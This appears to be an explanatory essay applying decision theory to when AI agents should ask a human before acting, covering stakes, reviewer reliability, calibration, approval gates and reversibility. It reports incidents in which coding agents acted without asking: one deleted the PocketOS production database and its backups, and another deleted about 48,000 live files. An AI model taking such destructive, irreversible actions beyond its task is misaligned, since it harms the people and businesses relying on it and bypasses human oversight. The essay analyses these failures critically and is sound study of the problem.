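# How Often an AI Agent Should Ask a Human: The Effects of Stakes, Human Reliability and Agent Competence

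## What decides whether an agent should ask or act?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It can edit files, run commands, book flights or steer a robot arm without a person specifying each step. Most agents can also stop and ask a person a question. Asking takes that person's time and delays the work, but acting without asking occasionally does far more harm, so the agent needs a rule for which decisions to make alone. Decision theorists worked out the core of such a rule decades before language models existed, and its simplest version can be written in one line.

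In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all the backups. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public record of AI incidents. The agent had been trying to fix a mismatched credential in a test environment by itself. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the explanation the agent generated afterwards: "I should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution." Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Whether it should have asked is easier to judge, because that depends on four quantities that have little to do with the model's inner workings.

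### The rule

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder that looks like leftover test data. The probability that this action is wrong, e, is 0.10, meaning that one folder in ten of this kind holds something that somebody needs. The stakes, L, are the loss if a wrong deletion goes ahead, say 200 minutes of work to rebuild the files. The loss from asking, c, covers the person's time, the interruption and the delay to the task, say 4 minutes in total. The person can be wrong too, and h is the probability that their answer in this case is wrong, say 0.03.

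If the agent acts, it loses L with probability e and loses nothing otherwise, so acting costs eL on average. That is 0.10 × 200, or 20 minutes. If the agent asks, it pays c for certain and then does what the person says, which turns out wrong with probability h. Asking therefore costs hL + c on average: 6 minutes plus 4, or 10. The agent should ask. In general, asking is the cheaper choice when

eL > hL + c,

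and dividing both sides by L gives

e > h + c/L.

The right-hand side is the asking threshold, e*, the lowest probability of agent error at which asking is worthwhile. For the folder, it is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. At that value, the expected loss is 10 minutes whether the agent asks or acts. If the agent's error probability had been 0.02, the expected loss would have been 4 minutes from acting and 10 from asking, so the agent should have acted.

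The formula includes h even when questions take no time or money, because there is no point in deferring to someone who is more likely to be wrong than the agent. The other term, c/L, is the time or money a question takes as a fraction of the stakes. Either unit works as long as c and L share it. If h and c/L add up to 1 or more, the agent should never ask, and this always happens when c is as large as L. In the PocketOS case, c was tiny compared with L. Even counting only the 30 hours of outage, as if a single person had lost them, L is already 1,800 minutes, so a four-minute question adds about 0.002 to the threshold.

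The same inequality can be rearranged as (e − h)L > c. The left side, 14 minutes in the folder case, is the value of the answer to the agent before subtracting c. Decision theorists call this the value of information, an idea that goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents that have many possible actions and questions. The agent first estimates how well its best available action would turn out now. Then it simulates the replies a user might give to a question, finds the best action after each reply, and averages the results according to how likely each reply is. The question's value is this average minus the first estimate. The agent asks the question with the largest value if that value exceeds the burden on the user, and otherwise acts.

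Dong and colleagues' agent weighs a reply and may still do what it had planned. If its probabilities are sound, information it is free to ignore can't have negative expected value. Under the basic rule, however, the agent follows the answer, so asking an unreliable person can do harm.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to software that acts on a user's behalf. LookOut, his test system at Microsoft, read an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the software does and what the user wanted. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the best option is the one whose line is highest. The best option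 changes at two thresholds. The software should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one.

Horvitz also describes how circumstances shift these thresholds. An unwanted calendar window is worse for a user who is focused on another task, so the software needs a higher probability before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the software does nothing, so it can act at a lower probability. The basic rule for agents keeps only the threshold between asking and acting, because the agent already has a task and the model leaves out the option of doing nothing.

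### The same rule as a confidence level

LookOut's thresholds were probabilities of being right, and much of the recent literature also works in confidence. An agent whose error probability is e has confidence 1 − e, so "ask when e is above e*" and "act only when confidence is at least 1 − e*" are the same rule. For the folder, the agent needs at least 95% confidence to act. The two thresholds are easy to confuse when comparing papers because they move in opposite directions. When e* falls, the required confidence rises, and the agent asks more.

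*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a confidence threshold of q − γ/L for an agent that has finished its work and must decide whether to hand the problem on. Here q is the probability that the helper gets it right and γ is the cost of the handover. The helper in the paper is a stronger AI model, but the algebra is the same for a person. Substituting 1 − h for q and c for γ gives 1 − h − c/L, which is 1 − e*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes a human who is never wrong, so h is zero and the minimum confidence for acting is 1 − c/L. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent should act when it is at least 75% confident and ask when its chance of being wrong is above 0.25.

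*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. A scripted stand-in for the human names the true cause 80% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. In the remaining 15%, the reply is something like "hard to say from here", and the robot has to use its own diagnosis. To account for these unhelpful replies, the basic threshold is divided by the 85% of replies that contain an answer, which gives (0.05 + 3/10) / 0.85, or about 0.41. A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

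Pathak and Krishna then vary only the penalty for asking. Their results are confidence levels, which the last column converts.

| Cost of one question | Minimum confidence for acting | Asking threshold (e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 10 | none: never ask | above 1 |

### Threshold and ask rate

The threshold applies to one decision at a time. An observer sees the ask rate, which is the share of decisions on which the agent asks. This rate depends on both the threshold and how the agent's error probabilities are distributed across its decisions.

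Three agents that all use the folder threshold of 0.05 can ask at very different rates. Suppose each makes a hundred decisions. The first has an error probability of 0.01 on ninety of them and 0.30 on the other ten, so it asks ten times. The second has an error probability of 0.04 on every decision, almost the same average as the first (0.039), but it never asks. The third has an error probability of 0.06 on every decision and asks all hundred times. None of the three is more cautious than the others. Even a large increase in the first agent's threshold, from 0.05 to 0.20, would leave its ask rate at 10%. One can therefore infer little about an agent's threshold from how often it asks without also knowing how hard its decisions were.

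### Calibration

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its own e. Real agents can only estimate it, and the rule is only as good as the estimate. Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right, whether the agent states that confidence or only acts on it. A well-calibrated agent makes the correct decision nine times in ten when it is 90% confident.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent that overrates its accuracy by a constant amount behaves as if its asking threshold were higher by that amount, and one that underrates itself behaves as if the threshold were lower. Suppose the folder agent is overconfident by 0.04. It now acts alone until its true error probability reaches 0.09. When the true probability is 0.08, it estimates 0.04 and deletes the folder, which loses 16 minutes on average, compared with 10 for asking.

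Those six wasted minutes fall within a limit that Shaikh derives. At the correct threshold, the average time wasted is at most L times the average gap between the true probability and the estimate, which here is 200 × 0.04, or 8 minutes. A bad estimate does harm only when it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The true probability is then no further from the threshold than from the estimate, and the loss is L times its distance from the threshold. Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated decision rule. He also simulates the worst kind of failure, in which an agent that is about to get something wrong shows all the signs of success. When 30% of the would-be failures looked like this, final accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases the agent handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

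Something similar may explain a second accident with a coding agent. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment in 2026. It mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders, followed them into live working files, and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. The agent was probably not uncertain about what it was deleting, so its estimate of e would have been low and it would have gone ahead under any sensible threshold.

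An agent's error estimates also need to be accurate for each kind of decision, not only on average. If the agent with ninety easy decisions and ten hard ones reports an error probability of 0.039 every time, it is perfectly calibrated over the hundred decisions. But 0.039 is below the 0.05 threshold for asking, so the agent never asks, even on the ten decisions where it has a 30% chance of being wrong and each unasked question wastes 50 minutes on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models escalated. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the average estimate was 80% and the true accuracy was 78%. Yet the model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on comment moderation. Across all the models and conditions, overconfidence was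 more common than underconfidence, appearing in 201 of 304 combinations.

### What the rule predicts

In economics, comparative statics means changing one quantity, holding the rest fixed, and seeing how the best choice changes. The table above is an example. The predictions below start from the folder case, where the threshold is 0.05.

- **Higher stakes lower the threshold.** If a wrong deletion costs 2,000 minutes instead of 200, c/L shrinks to 0.002 and the threshold falls to 0.032.
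- **A less reliable human raises it.** With h at 0.10 the threshold is 0.12, and the deletion that deserved a question at the start no longer does.
- **A more competent agent asks less.** Its threshold stays where it was, since the agent's skill appears nowhere in h + c/L. What falls is e. An agent whose error probability on this folder drops from 0.10 to 0.04 slips under the threshold and stops asking.
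- **Frequent asking can weaken the answers.** A person who gets dozens of requests a day may start approving them unread, which is known as rubber-stamping. Then h climbs because of the agent's own earlier questions.

The first three predictions follow from simple algebra, but they can still fail for real agents because changing one variable may change others. A decision with ten times the stakes may also take the person ten times as long to judge, in which case c/L and the threshold stay the same. The fourth prediction contradicts the basic model, which treats h as a constant.

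That constant is one simplification. The model also assumes that the human's errors are unrelated to the agent's. But an agent that follows the rule asks only about cases it finds doubtful, and if people find those cases confusing too, h should be higher than the person's overall error rate. The model further assumes that the person's answer determines which action is taken. An approval gate, where the human can only allow or reject a proposed action, needs a longer formula, because rejecting a right action loses its benefit.

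The model also allows only two choices, to ask or to act. Pathak and Krishna give their robot a third, which is to check its own force sensors before asking a person. *CATWAY* (2026), a decision method for robots that take instructions in language, has the robot execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. Like Horvitz's scheme, it uses two thresholds, but they apply to the probability that the command is clear. The robot executes the command above the upper threshold, refuses it below the lower one, and asks if the probability is between the two or equal to either.

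## Why should the threshold for asking fall as the stakes rise, and when does it not?

A person may need the same four minutes to answer a question about a scratch file as one about a customer database. The answer about the database is worth far more, because the mistake it might prevent is more expensive. In the basic rule, e* = h + c/L, the stakes appear only in the last term, so differentiating with respect to L gives

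de*/dL = −c/L².

The minus sign means that higher stakes lower the threshold as long as c and h stay fixed. Because of the square, this effect shrinks quickly as L grows. When L is ten times as large, one more unit of L lowers the threshold by only a hundredth as much.

We can measure losses in questions by setting c to 1, so L = 100 means a wrong action is as bad as asking a hundred questions. We also suppose the person's answers are wrong 5% of the time.

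| Stakes (L) | c/L | Asking threshold (e*) | Change in e* per extra unit of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 | −0.000001 |

The threshold never drops below 0.05, the person's own error probability, no matter how high the stakes are. By L = 100, it has completed nine tenths of its fall from 0.15 to that limit. An agent that already asks correctly when a mistake would be 100 times as bad as asking a question therefore needs almost no adjustment when a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad.

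An agent with an error probability of 0.04 should never ask this person. At L = 100, its expected loss is 4 if it acts and 6 if it asks. At L = 1,000, the expected losses are 40 and 51, so raising the stakes makes asking worse relative to acting. An agent whose error probability e is above h should ask once L exceeds c/(e − h), which is 100 when e is 0.06 and 1,000 when e is 0.051.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the human is never wrong, which removes the limit, so with enough at stake their agent should ask about everything it isn't certain of. The highest stakes they use in training a model are 50 times the penalty for asking a question, which puts the threshold at 0.02. A human who is wrong 5% of the time would raise it to 0.07.

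### When the agent can also refrain

So far the agent has had to do something, with or without advice. It can often leave the task alone instead, and very high stakes make that attractive. Suppose the agent works behind an approval gate. The person rejects a share d of its wrong proposals (the catch rate) and a share f of its right ones (the false rejection rate). A right action that goes ahead brings a benefit B. The three options are then worth, on average:

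- acting: (1 − e)B − eL
- asking: (1 − e)(1 − f)B − e(1 − d)L − c
- refraining: 0

Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being wrong and a benefit 10 times as large as the burden of asking one question, and a good reviewer catches 80% of wrong proposals and rejects 5% of right ones.

| Stakes (L) | Acting | Asking | Refraining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 0 | act |
| 100 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 0 | ask |
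| 500 | −15.5 | 3.0 | 0 | ask |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | −2.0 | 0 | refrain |

Each extra unit of L takes 0.05 off the value of acting, 0.01 off the value of asking and nothing off refraining. Asking beats acting when

L > [c + (1 − e)fB] / (ed),

which is about 37 here. The top line is what asking costs, namely the question itself plus the benefit lost through false rejections. The bottom line is the chance that asking stops a wrong action. Asking beats refraining when

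L < [(1 − e)(1 − f)B − c] / [e(1 − d)],

or about 803. Above that, the wrong actions that slip past the reviewer cost more than the right ones bring in. The benefit has a ceiling and the loss doesn't, so any reviewer who misses a fixed share of errors eventually becomes too risky to rely on.

Doctors face a similar problem when deciding whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only in between. Outside that range, the chance that the test would change the right decision is too small to justify its risks and costs.

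The range of L in which asking is best narrows quickly as the reviewer gets worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands planted among a coding agent's permission prompts, and that users reject about 3% of such prompts. With these figures (d = 0.136 and f = 0.03), asking is the best choice only when L is between about 189 and 190, and even there it beats the alternatives by less than a hundredth of the cost of one question. With a catch rate of 0.05 and the same false rejection rate, asking is never the best choice, so the agent should act when L is below 190 and refrain when it is above.

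The number 190 keeps appearing because it is where acting and refraining are worth the same, with eL equal to (1 − e)B. If asking isn't worthwhile at that point, it isn't worthwhile anywhere. Substituting that value of L gives the condition for a window to exist:

(1 − e)B(d − f) > c.

In this example, the catch rate has to exceed the false rejection rate by more than 0.105. The good reviewer's gap of 0.75 is well above that, the testers' gap of 0.106 is barely above it, and a gap of 0.02 is too small.

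### Why the ask rate can rise and then fall

The same inequalities can be solved for e. The agent should ask when its error probability lies between

(c + fB) / (dL + fB) and [(1 − f)B − c] / [(1 − f)B + (1 − d)L].

The lower of these is the asking threshold for an approval gate. Unlike the basic threshold, it falls to zero as L grows. This is because the person at a gate can only stop an action, so a mistaken rejection loses B however high the stakes are, whereas in the basic model a mistaken answer can lead the agent to take a wrong action that loses L.

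The upper limit falls too, which makes the ask rate stop rising and start to fall. Suppose an agent with the good reviewer faces a hundred decisions. Its error probability is 0.01 on twenty of them, 0.05 on fifty and 0.20 on thirty.

| Stakes (L) | Asks when e is between | Acts | Asks | Refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 and 0.74 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.019 and 0.29 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 and 0.041 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

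The ask rate rises from 30% to 80%, then falls to 20%. The agent never acts alone at L = 1,000, but someone who counted only questions might conclude that it had become reckless. A test of whether an agent responds sensibly to stakes therefore has to count refusals as well as questions.

Some deployed agents already make this three-way choice in a cruder form. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks dangerous actions, automatically approves low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a human. Designers sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Anthropic has a category of "hard denies" for its coding agent, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. The automated reviewer is designed never to approve these, so a user who wants one has to switch out of the automated review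 mode or run the command personally.

Refraining can also cause a loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with agents that act on stored memories, assigns an explicit loss to abstaining. The agent acts only if its expected loss from acting is no greater than this and the action also passes two limits on risk. Suppose that, in the example above, leaving the task undone is as bad as asking 5 questions, perhaps because of a missed deadline, and that a rejection by the reviewer has the same effect. The window for asking then moves from 37–803 to about 48–1,259. The agent needs a stronger reason to ask because it risks a rejection, but it should also keep asking at higher stakes before giving up.

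### When a proper review costs more

All of this assumes that c stays fixed as L changes. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question about one folder, but less so for a change to a payment system, where the person may have to read a long list of edits and consult a colleague before giving a useful answer.

If c depends on L, the basic threshold falls as L rises only while c grows by a smaller percentage than L. In the table's middle row, c = 1, L = 100 and the threshold is 0.06. If the stakes rise tenfold and the review takes three times as long, the threshold falls to 0.053. If the review takes twenty times as long, the threshold rises to 0.07. If a review has a fixed part and a part proportional to the stakes, such as c = 1 + 0.01L, the threshold still falls as the stakes rise, but towards 0.06 instead of 0.05.

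At an approval gate, a higher review cost narrows the range of stakes where asking is best, at both ends. If the good reviewer's time costs 5 instead of 1, that range runs from about 137 to 403. If it costs more than about 7.1, asking is never best, because a review can't be worth more than the benefit it preserves.

Experiments on people working for higher rewards hint at how fast c grows. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that tend to produce biased answers, and raised the reward a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. Response times rose by 40%. If c grew at that rate, the threshold would fall almost exactly as in the first table, from 0.15 at L = 10 to 0.0514 at L = 1,000. The 40% is probably an underestimate for agents' questions, because the students faced the same sort of problem at every level of reward, while a dangerous change to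 a production system often comes with more material to check. It also measures how long people chose to spend, which may be less than a proper review would need.

### Do people look harder when more is at risk?

More careful review at higher stakes would strengthen the case for asking. In the basic rule, it lowers h, the person's error probability. If h fell from 0.05 at L = 100 to 0.02 at L = 1,000, the threshold would fall from 0.06 to 0.021. If h stayed at 0.05, the threshold would fall only to 0.051. At a gate, more careful review raises d and extends the window upwards.

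There is decent evidence that people adjust their attention to the size of the reward. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found this when subjects looked at screens of red and blue balls and judged, for instance, whether 49 or 51 out of a hundred were red. But Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, found that mistakes responded less to incentives than predicted by the standard model, which assumes that the cost of attention is proportional to the amount of uncertainty it removes. Enke and colleagues' students did only slightly better or no better at all, despite their extra time.

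Studies disagree on whether higher stakes make people better or worse at catching an AI's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when they could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found the opposite. Its 52 participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group was told that the disease was mild and that 75% accuracy would earn the full £1.50 bonus. The other was told that it was life-threatening and that they needed 90% accuracy for a £4.50 bonus. The higher-stakes group took longer over its diagnoses and accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

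Johnson's detailed estimates cover cases in which the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that people would stick to their correct diagnosis. In the raised-stakes group, the extra time made almost no difference. Johnson suggests that the creatures were hard enough to diagnose that people doubted their own judgment and deferred under pressure. That would also help to explain the conflict with Vasconcelos et al., since effort can only catch errors that the reviewer is able to recognize. The study is small, though, and both groups gave the task the same median rating for importance, so it isn't clear how much the higher stakes registered with participants.

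People can also only respond to the stakes they notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work more closely when the task seemed important and when they had time. The researchers then watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. If a destructive command looks routine, people will probably check it no more closely than a routine one, however large its L is.

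A reviewer who rejects anything doubtful can catch more errors without looking any harder. Suppose the good reviewer, when told that the stakes are high, becomes strict enough to catch 95% of wrong proposals but also rejects 20% of right ones. Asking is then worthwhile up to L = 2,640 instead of 803. At low stakes the strict standard rejects too many good actions, so the reviewer should be lenient below about L = 190 and strict above it. Mungan makes a similar point about medicine in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. Many tests return a number, and the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Treating the test's accuracy as fixed makes testing look less useful than it is. If reviewers adjust their standards sensibly, a window calculated with constant d and f is likewise too narrow.

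In the running example, asking beats refraining only if the catch rate is at least 84% at L = 1,000 and 98% at L = 10,000. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If the benefit of such a change were worth only 10 questions, that advice would make sense only if people did vastly better on these changes than the testers who caught 13.6%. They may do somewhat better, since users reject 39% of the plans that the coding agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. But a rejection isn't necessarily a caught error, and nothing in the incentive experiments suggests that attention alone would raise the catch rate from 14% to 84%.

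### What if nobody can put a price on the stakes?

All these numbers depend on L, which is mostly guesswork. It's hard to say how many four-minute questions would be as bad as a leaked customer list, and two sensible people's estimates might differ by a factor of ten.

Research on juries suggests that users might agree on which of two mistakes is worse even if they would put different dollar values on them. In Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein's *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), people eligible for jury service largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were much more erratic. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade report in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law* that judgments on a scale from 0 to 6 were fairly uniform across race, age, education, wealth and gender. These were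 personal injury cases, so the parallel with software accidents is loose. Still, the findings are a reason to sort an agent's actions into a few grades of severity rather than ask each user to put a dollar value on mistakes.

Much of the theory requires only a ranking of decisions by their stakes. If two decisions differ only in their stakes, and the basic rule tells the agent to ask about the less serious one, it should also ask about the more serious one. At a gate with fixed d, f and c, the best choice moves from acting to asking to refraining as the stakes rise. It may skip asking, but it never moves back. An agent that asks before a minor deletion but makes an otherwise identical major one without asking is therefore making a mistake, however many minutes each deletion is worth.

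Two conclusions don't depend on L. Under the basic rule, an agent whose error probability is below h has no reason to ask. The condition for the window to exist, (1 − e)B(d − f) > c, involves only the benefit, the cost of asking and the error rates. A company could therefore find that its approval prompts are useless at every level of stakes without estimating the loss from an accident.

Setting the thresholds does require numbers, but someone can choose a threshold directly and work out the implied utilities afterwards. Horvitz let users of his scheduling assistant do this, and noted that such a choice implies a set of utilities even if nobody has written them down. With h = 0.05 and c = 1, a user who wants to be asked whenever the chance of error exceeds 6% is behaving as if a mistake were as bad as 100 questions. If 100 seems far too low for a production database, the user should choose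 a lower threshold.

Underestimating the stakes can also do more damage than overestimating them. Under the basic rule, an agent that overestimates L asks some unnecessary questions, but loses at most c on any one decision. An agent that underestimates L by a factor of k can lose up to (k − 1)c. If the true stakes are 100 and the agent assumes 10, it will act alone on a decision with an error probability just under 0.15. Its expected loss is then nearly 15, compared with 6 if it had asked.

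So an agent that is unsure of the stakes should lean towards a high estimate. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) recommends a low estimate of the cost of failure for a problem with the same algebra, deciding whether to use an AI agent in place of a chat tool. A low estimate is cautious there because the agent must then offer a bigger gain in reliability to justify its extra price. If an agent used a low estimate to decide whether to ask a human, it would need to expect a bigger gain from asking, so it would ask fewer questions.

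Overestimating the stakes does more harm when the agent can refrain from acting. With the good reviewer and true stakes of 500, asking is worth 3.0. An agent that estimates the stakes at 1,000 gives up on the task instead of asking and loses the full 3.0, which is three times the cost of asking.

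## How much does it matter whether the action can be undone?

So far, L has been the loss from a wrong action that nobody corrects. But an agent told to clean up a Downloads folder might move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Permanent deletion is riskier. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that this kind of irreversibility lowered the rate at which ten models acted by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. How much irreversibility should matter depends on how likely someone is to notice the mistake while the file is still in the Trash.

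Let v be the probability that someone notices a wrong action and undoes it in time, and u the cost of undoing it. A wrong action then loses, on average,

(1 − v)L + vu.

This effective loss replaces L in the basic rule. If L is 1,000, u is 5 and v is 0.95, the effective loss is 50 + 4.75, or about 55. With c = 1 and a person whose answers are wrong 5% of the time, the error probability above which the agent should ask rises from 0.051 to 0.068. An agent with an error probability of 0.06 should therefore ask before the irreversible version of the action but go ahead with the reversible one.

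| Probability of a timely undo (v) | Effective loss | c as a share of it | Asking threshold (e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 502.5 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 0.95 | 54.75 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 14.95 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

An undo that works half the time halves the loss but hardly changes the threshold. Almost all of the change happens as v rises through the last few percentage points before 1, so an agent needs good evidence that v is close to 1 before it asks much less often.

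That evidence has to cover people as well as software, because v is the chance that someone notices the error in time multiplied by the chance that the undo then works. If nobody notices the error in time, v is zero and the loss is still 1,000. Suppose people discover 60% of errors before a backup expires, and the backup restores correctly 99% of the time. The effective loss is then about 409. A perfect backup would reduce it only to 403, whereas discovering 90% of errors would reduce it to about 113.

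Better recovery can also make an agent ask more. In the approval gate example, with a good reviewer, a 5% chance of error and a benefit of 10, the agent should refrain at L = 1,000. If v is 0.95, asking becomes the best choice, worth 7.5 compared with 6.8 for acting. If v is 0.99, acting is best, worth 8.8 compared with 7.9 for asking. A company that improves its backups might therefore get more questions at first, as its agents ask about tasks they used to leave alone.

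### When is an action really reversible?

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Many actions fail the third condition. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, for example, that reverting a local file doesn't retract a software release.

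Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue covers 536 agent tools, of which 203 change something. It lists 115 of those as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. The count of 31 may be too high, because when one author, with AI assistance, rated a sample that included all 31, they rated only two tools in the whole sample as restorable.

Agents seem to rarely take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million looked irreversible. Claude classified each action individually. Almost half the sample was software engineering, so the share could be quite different in other kinds of work. At that rate, asking before every irreversible action would take about eight questions per thousand actions.

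Many of those eight would still be unnecessary. When an action can't be undone, the effective loss stays at L, but L can be small. For example, if a mistake in a thank-you message to a customer is only twice as bad as a question, the threshold is 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55, even though the message can't be unsent.

The cost of undoing, u, tends to grow while an error goes unnoticed, because people build on the result. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then edited a different paragraph. Undoing the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A merge kept the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also destroyed a row added afterwards, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

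It is also hard to know v in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a "reversibility ratio" that depends on the task's tools and is known before the work begins. Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests suggest that knowing the tool isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. Reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. In the PocketOS accident, the agent deleted both the database and the backups that would normally be used to restore it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and even rarer for external effects such as payments.

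### The value of waiting

Economists have a separate argument for caution about irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when its owner would learn more about the consequences later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who leaves the forest standing can still build the road after learning what the forest is worth, but a planner who has already built the road learns this too late to save the forest.

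The option value of waiting is the gain from being able to use that information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

E[max] − max E.

This is the value of information again, except that the agent gets the information without asking. The value is the difference between E[max], the average payoff from choosing after the information arrives, and max E, the best average payoff from choosing now. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

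Suppose an agent is about to permanently delete some old data exports. There is a 1% chance that somebody still needs them. Deleting them loses 100 if so and gains 10 if not. Deleting them now is therefore worth 9.9 − 1, or 8.9, while asking the good reviewer is worth 8.2. An agent that compares only these two options will delete the exports immediately. But if a usage report due tomorrow will show whether anyone needs them, waiting is worth 9.9 before subtracting any loss from the delay. The option value is the difference between 9.9 and 8.9, which is 1, so the agent should wait if a day's delay loses less than that. If the agent could instead move the exports to a folder, and someone would certainly restore them if they were needed, with a loss of only 5, acting now would be worth 9.85 and waiting would gain at most 0.05.

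Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that a correct analysis of what the decision-maker may learn already includes option value, so it isn't an extra penalty to add to every irreversible action. The basic rule counts what the agent learns from the person's answer but leaves out information that will arrive later from other sources. An agent can correct this by treating waiting as another option, or by letting the person reply "not yet". Arrow and Fisher themselves stressed that irreversibility doesn't rule out an action. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for business investment, which is to commit only when deferring costs more than the information from waiting is worth.

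The argument fails when no new information is coming. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. If there were no usage report, and nobody knew what the exports were for, the agent would know no more tomorrow than it does today.

It can also fail when delay itself does irreversible harm. The OECD's example is climate policy, where postponing expensive controls allows more warming. An agent that sees an intruder using a stolen password has a similar problem, since the intruder may copy more data while the agent waits for a reply. Locking the account is easy to reverse, so the agent should lock it first and ask afterwards.

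Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. This strengthens the case for acting now, though perhaps only on a small scale. An agent that can't tell whether a new setting will break a service could try it on one server before changing the rest.

### Where the question belongs in a sequence

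Most tasks take many steps, only a few of which are irreversible. Suppose an agent is moving a company to a new database. It copies the data, converts the copy, tests it, switches the website over and deletes the old database. Every step except the deletion can be undone. The deletion has a 10% chance of being a mistake, which would lose 1,000, and the earlier steps take work worth 8.

At the start, the person sees only a plan, and 5% of their answers are wrong. Just before the deletion, they can look at the working copy and the test results, and 1% are wrong.

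| When the agent asks | Question | Wasted work | Loss from a wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| Before deleting | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 11.8 |
| After deleting | 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 101.8 |

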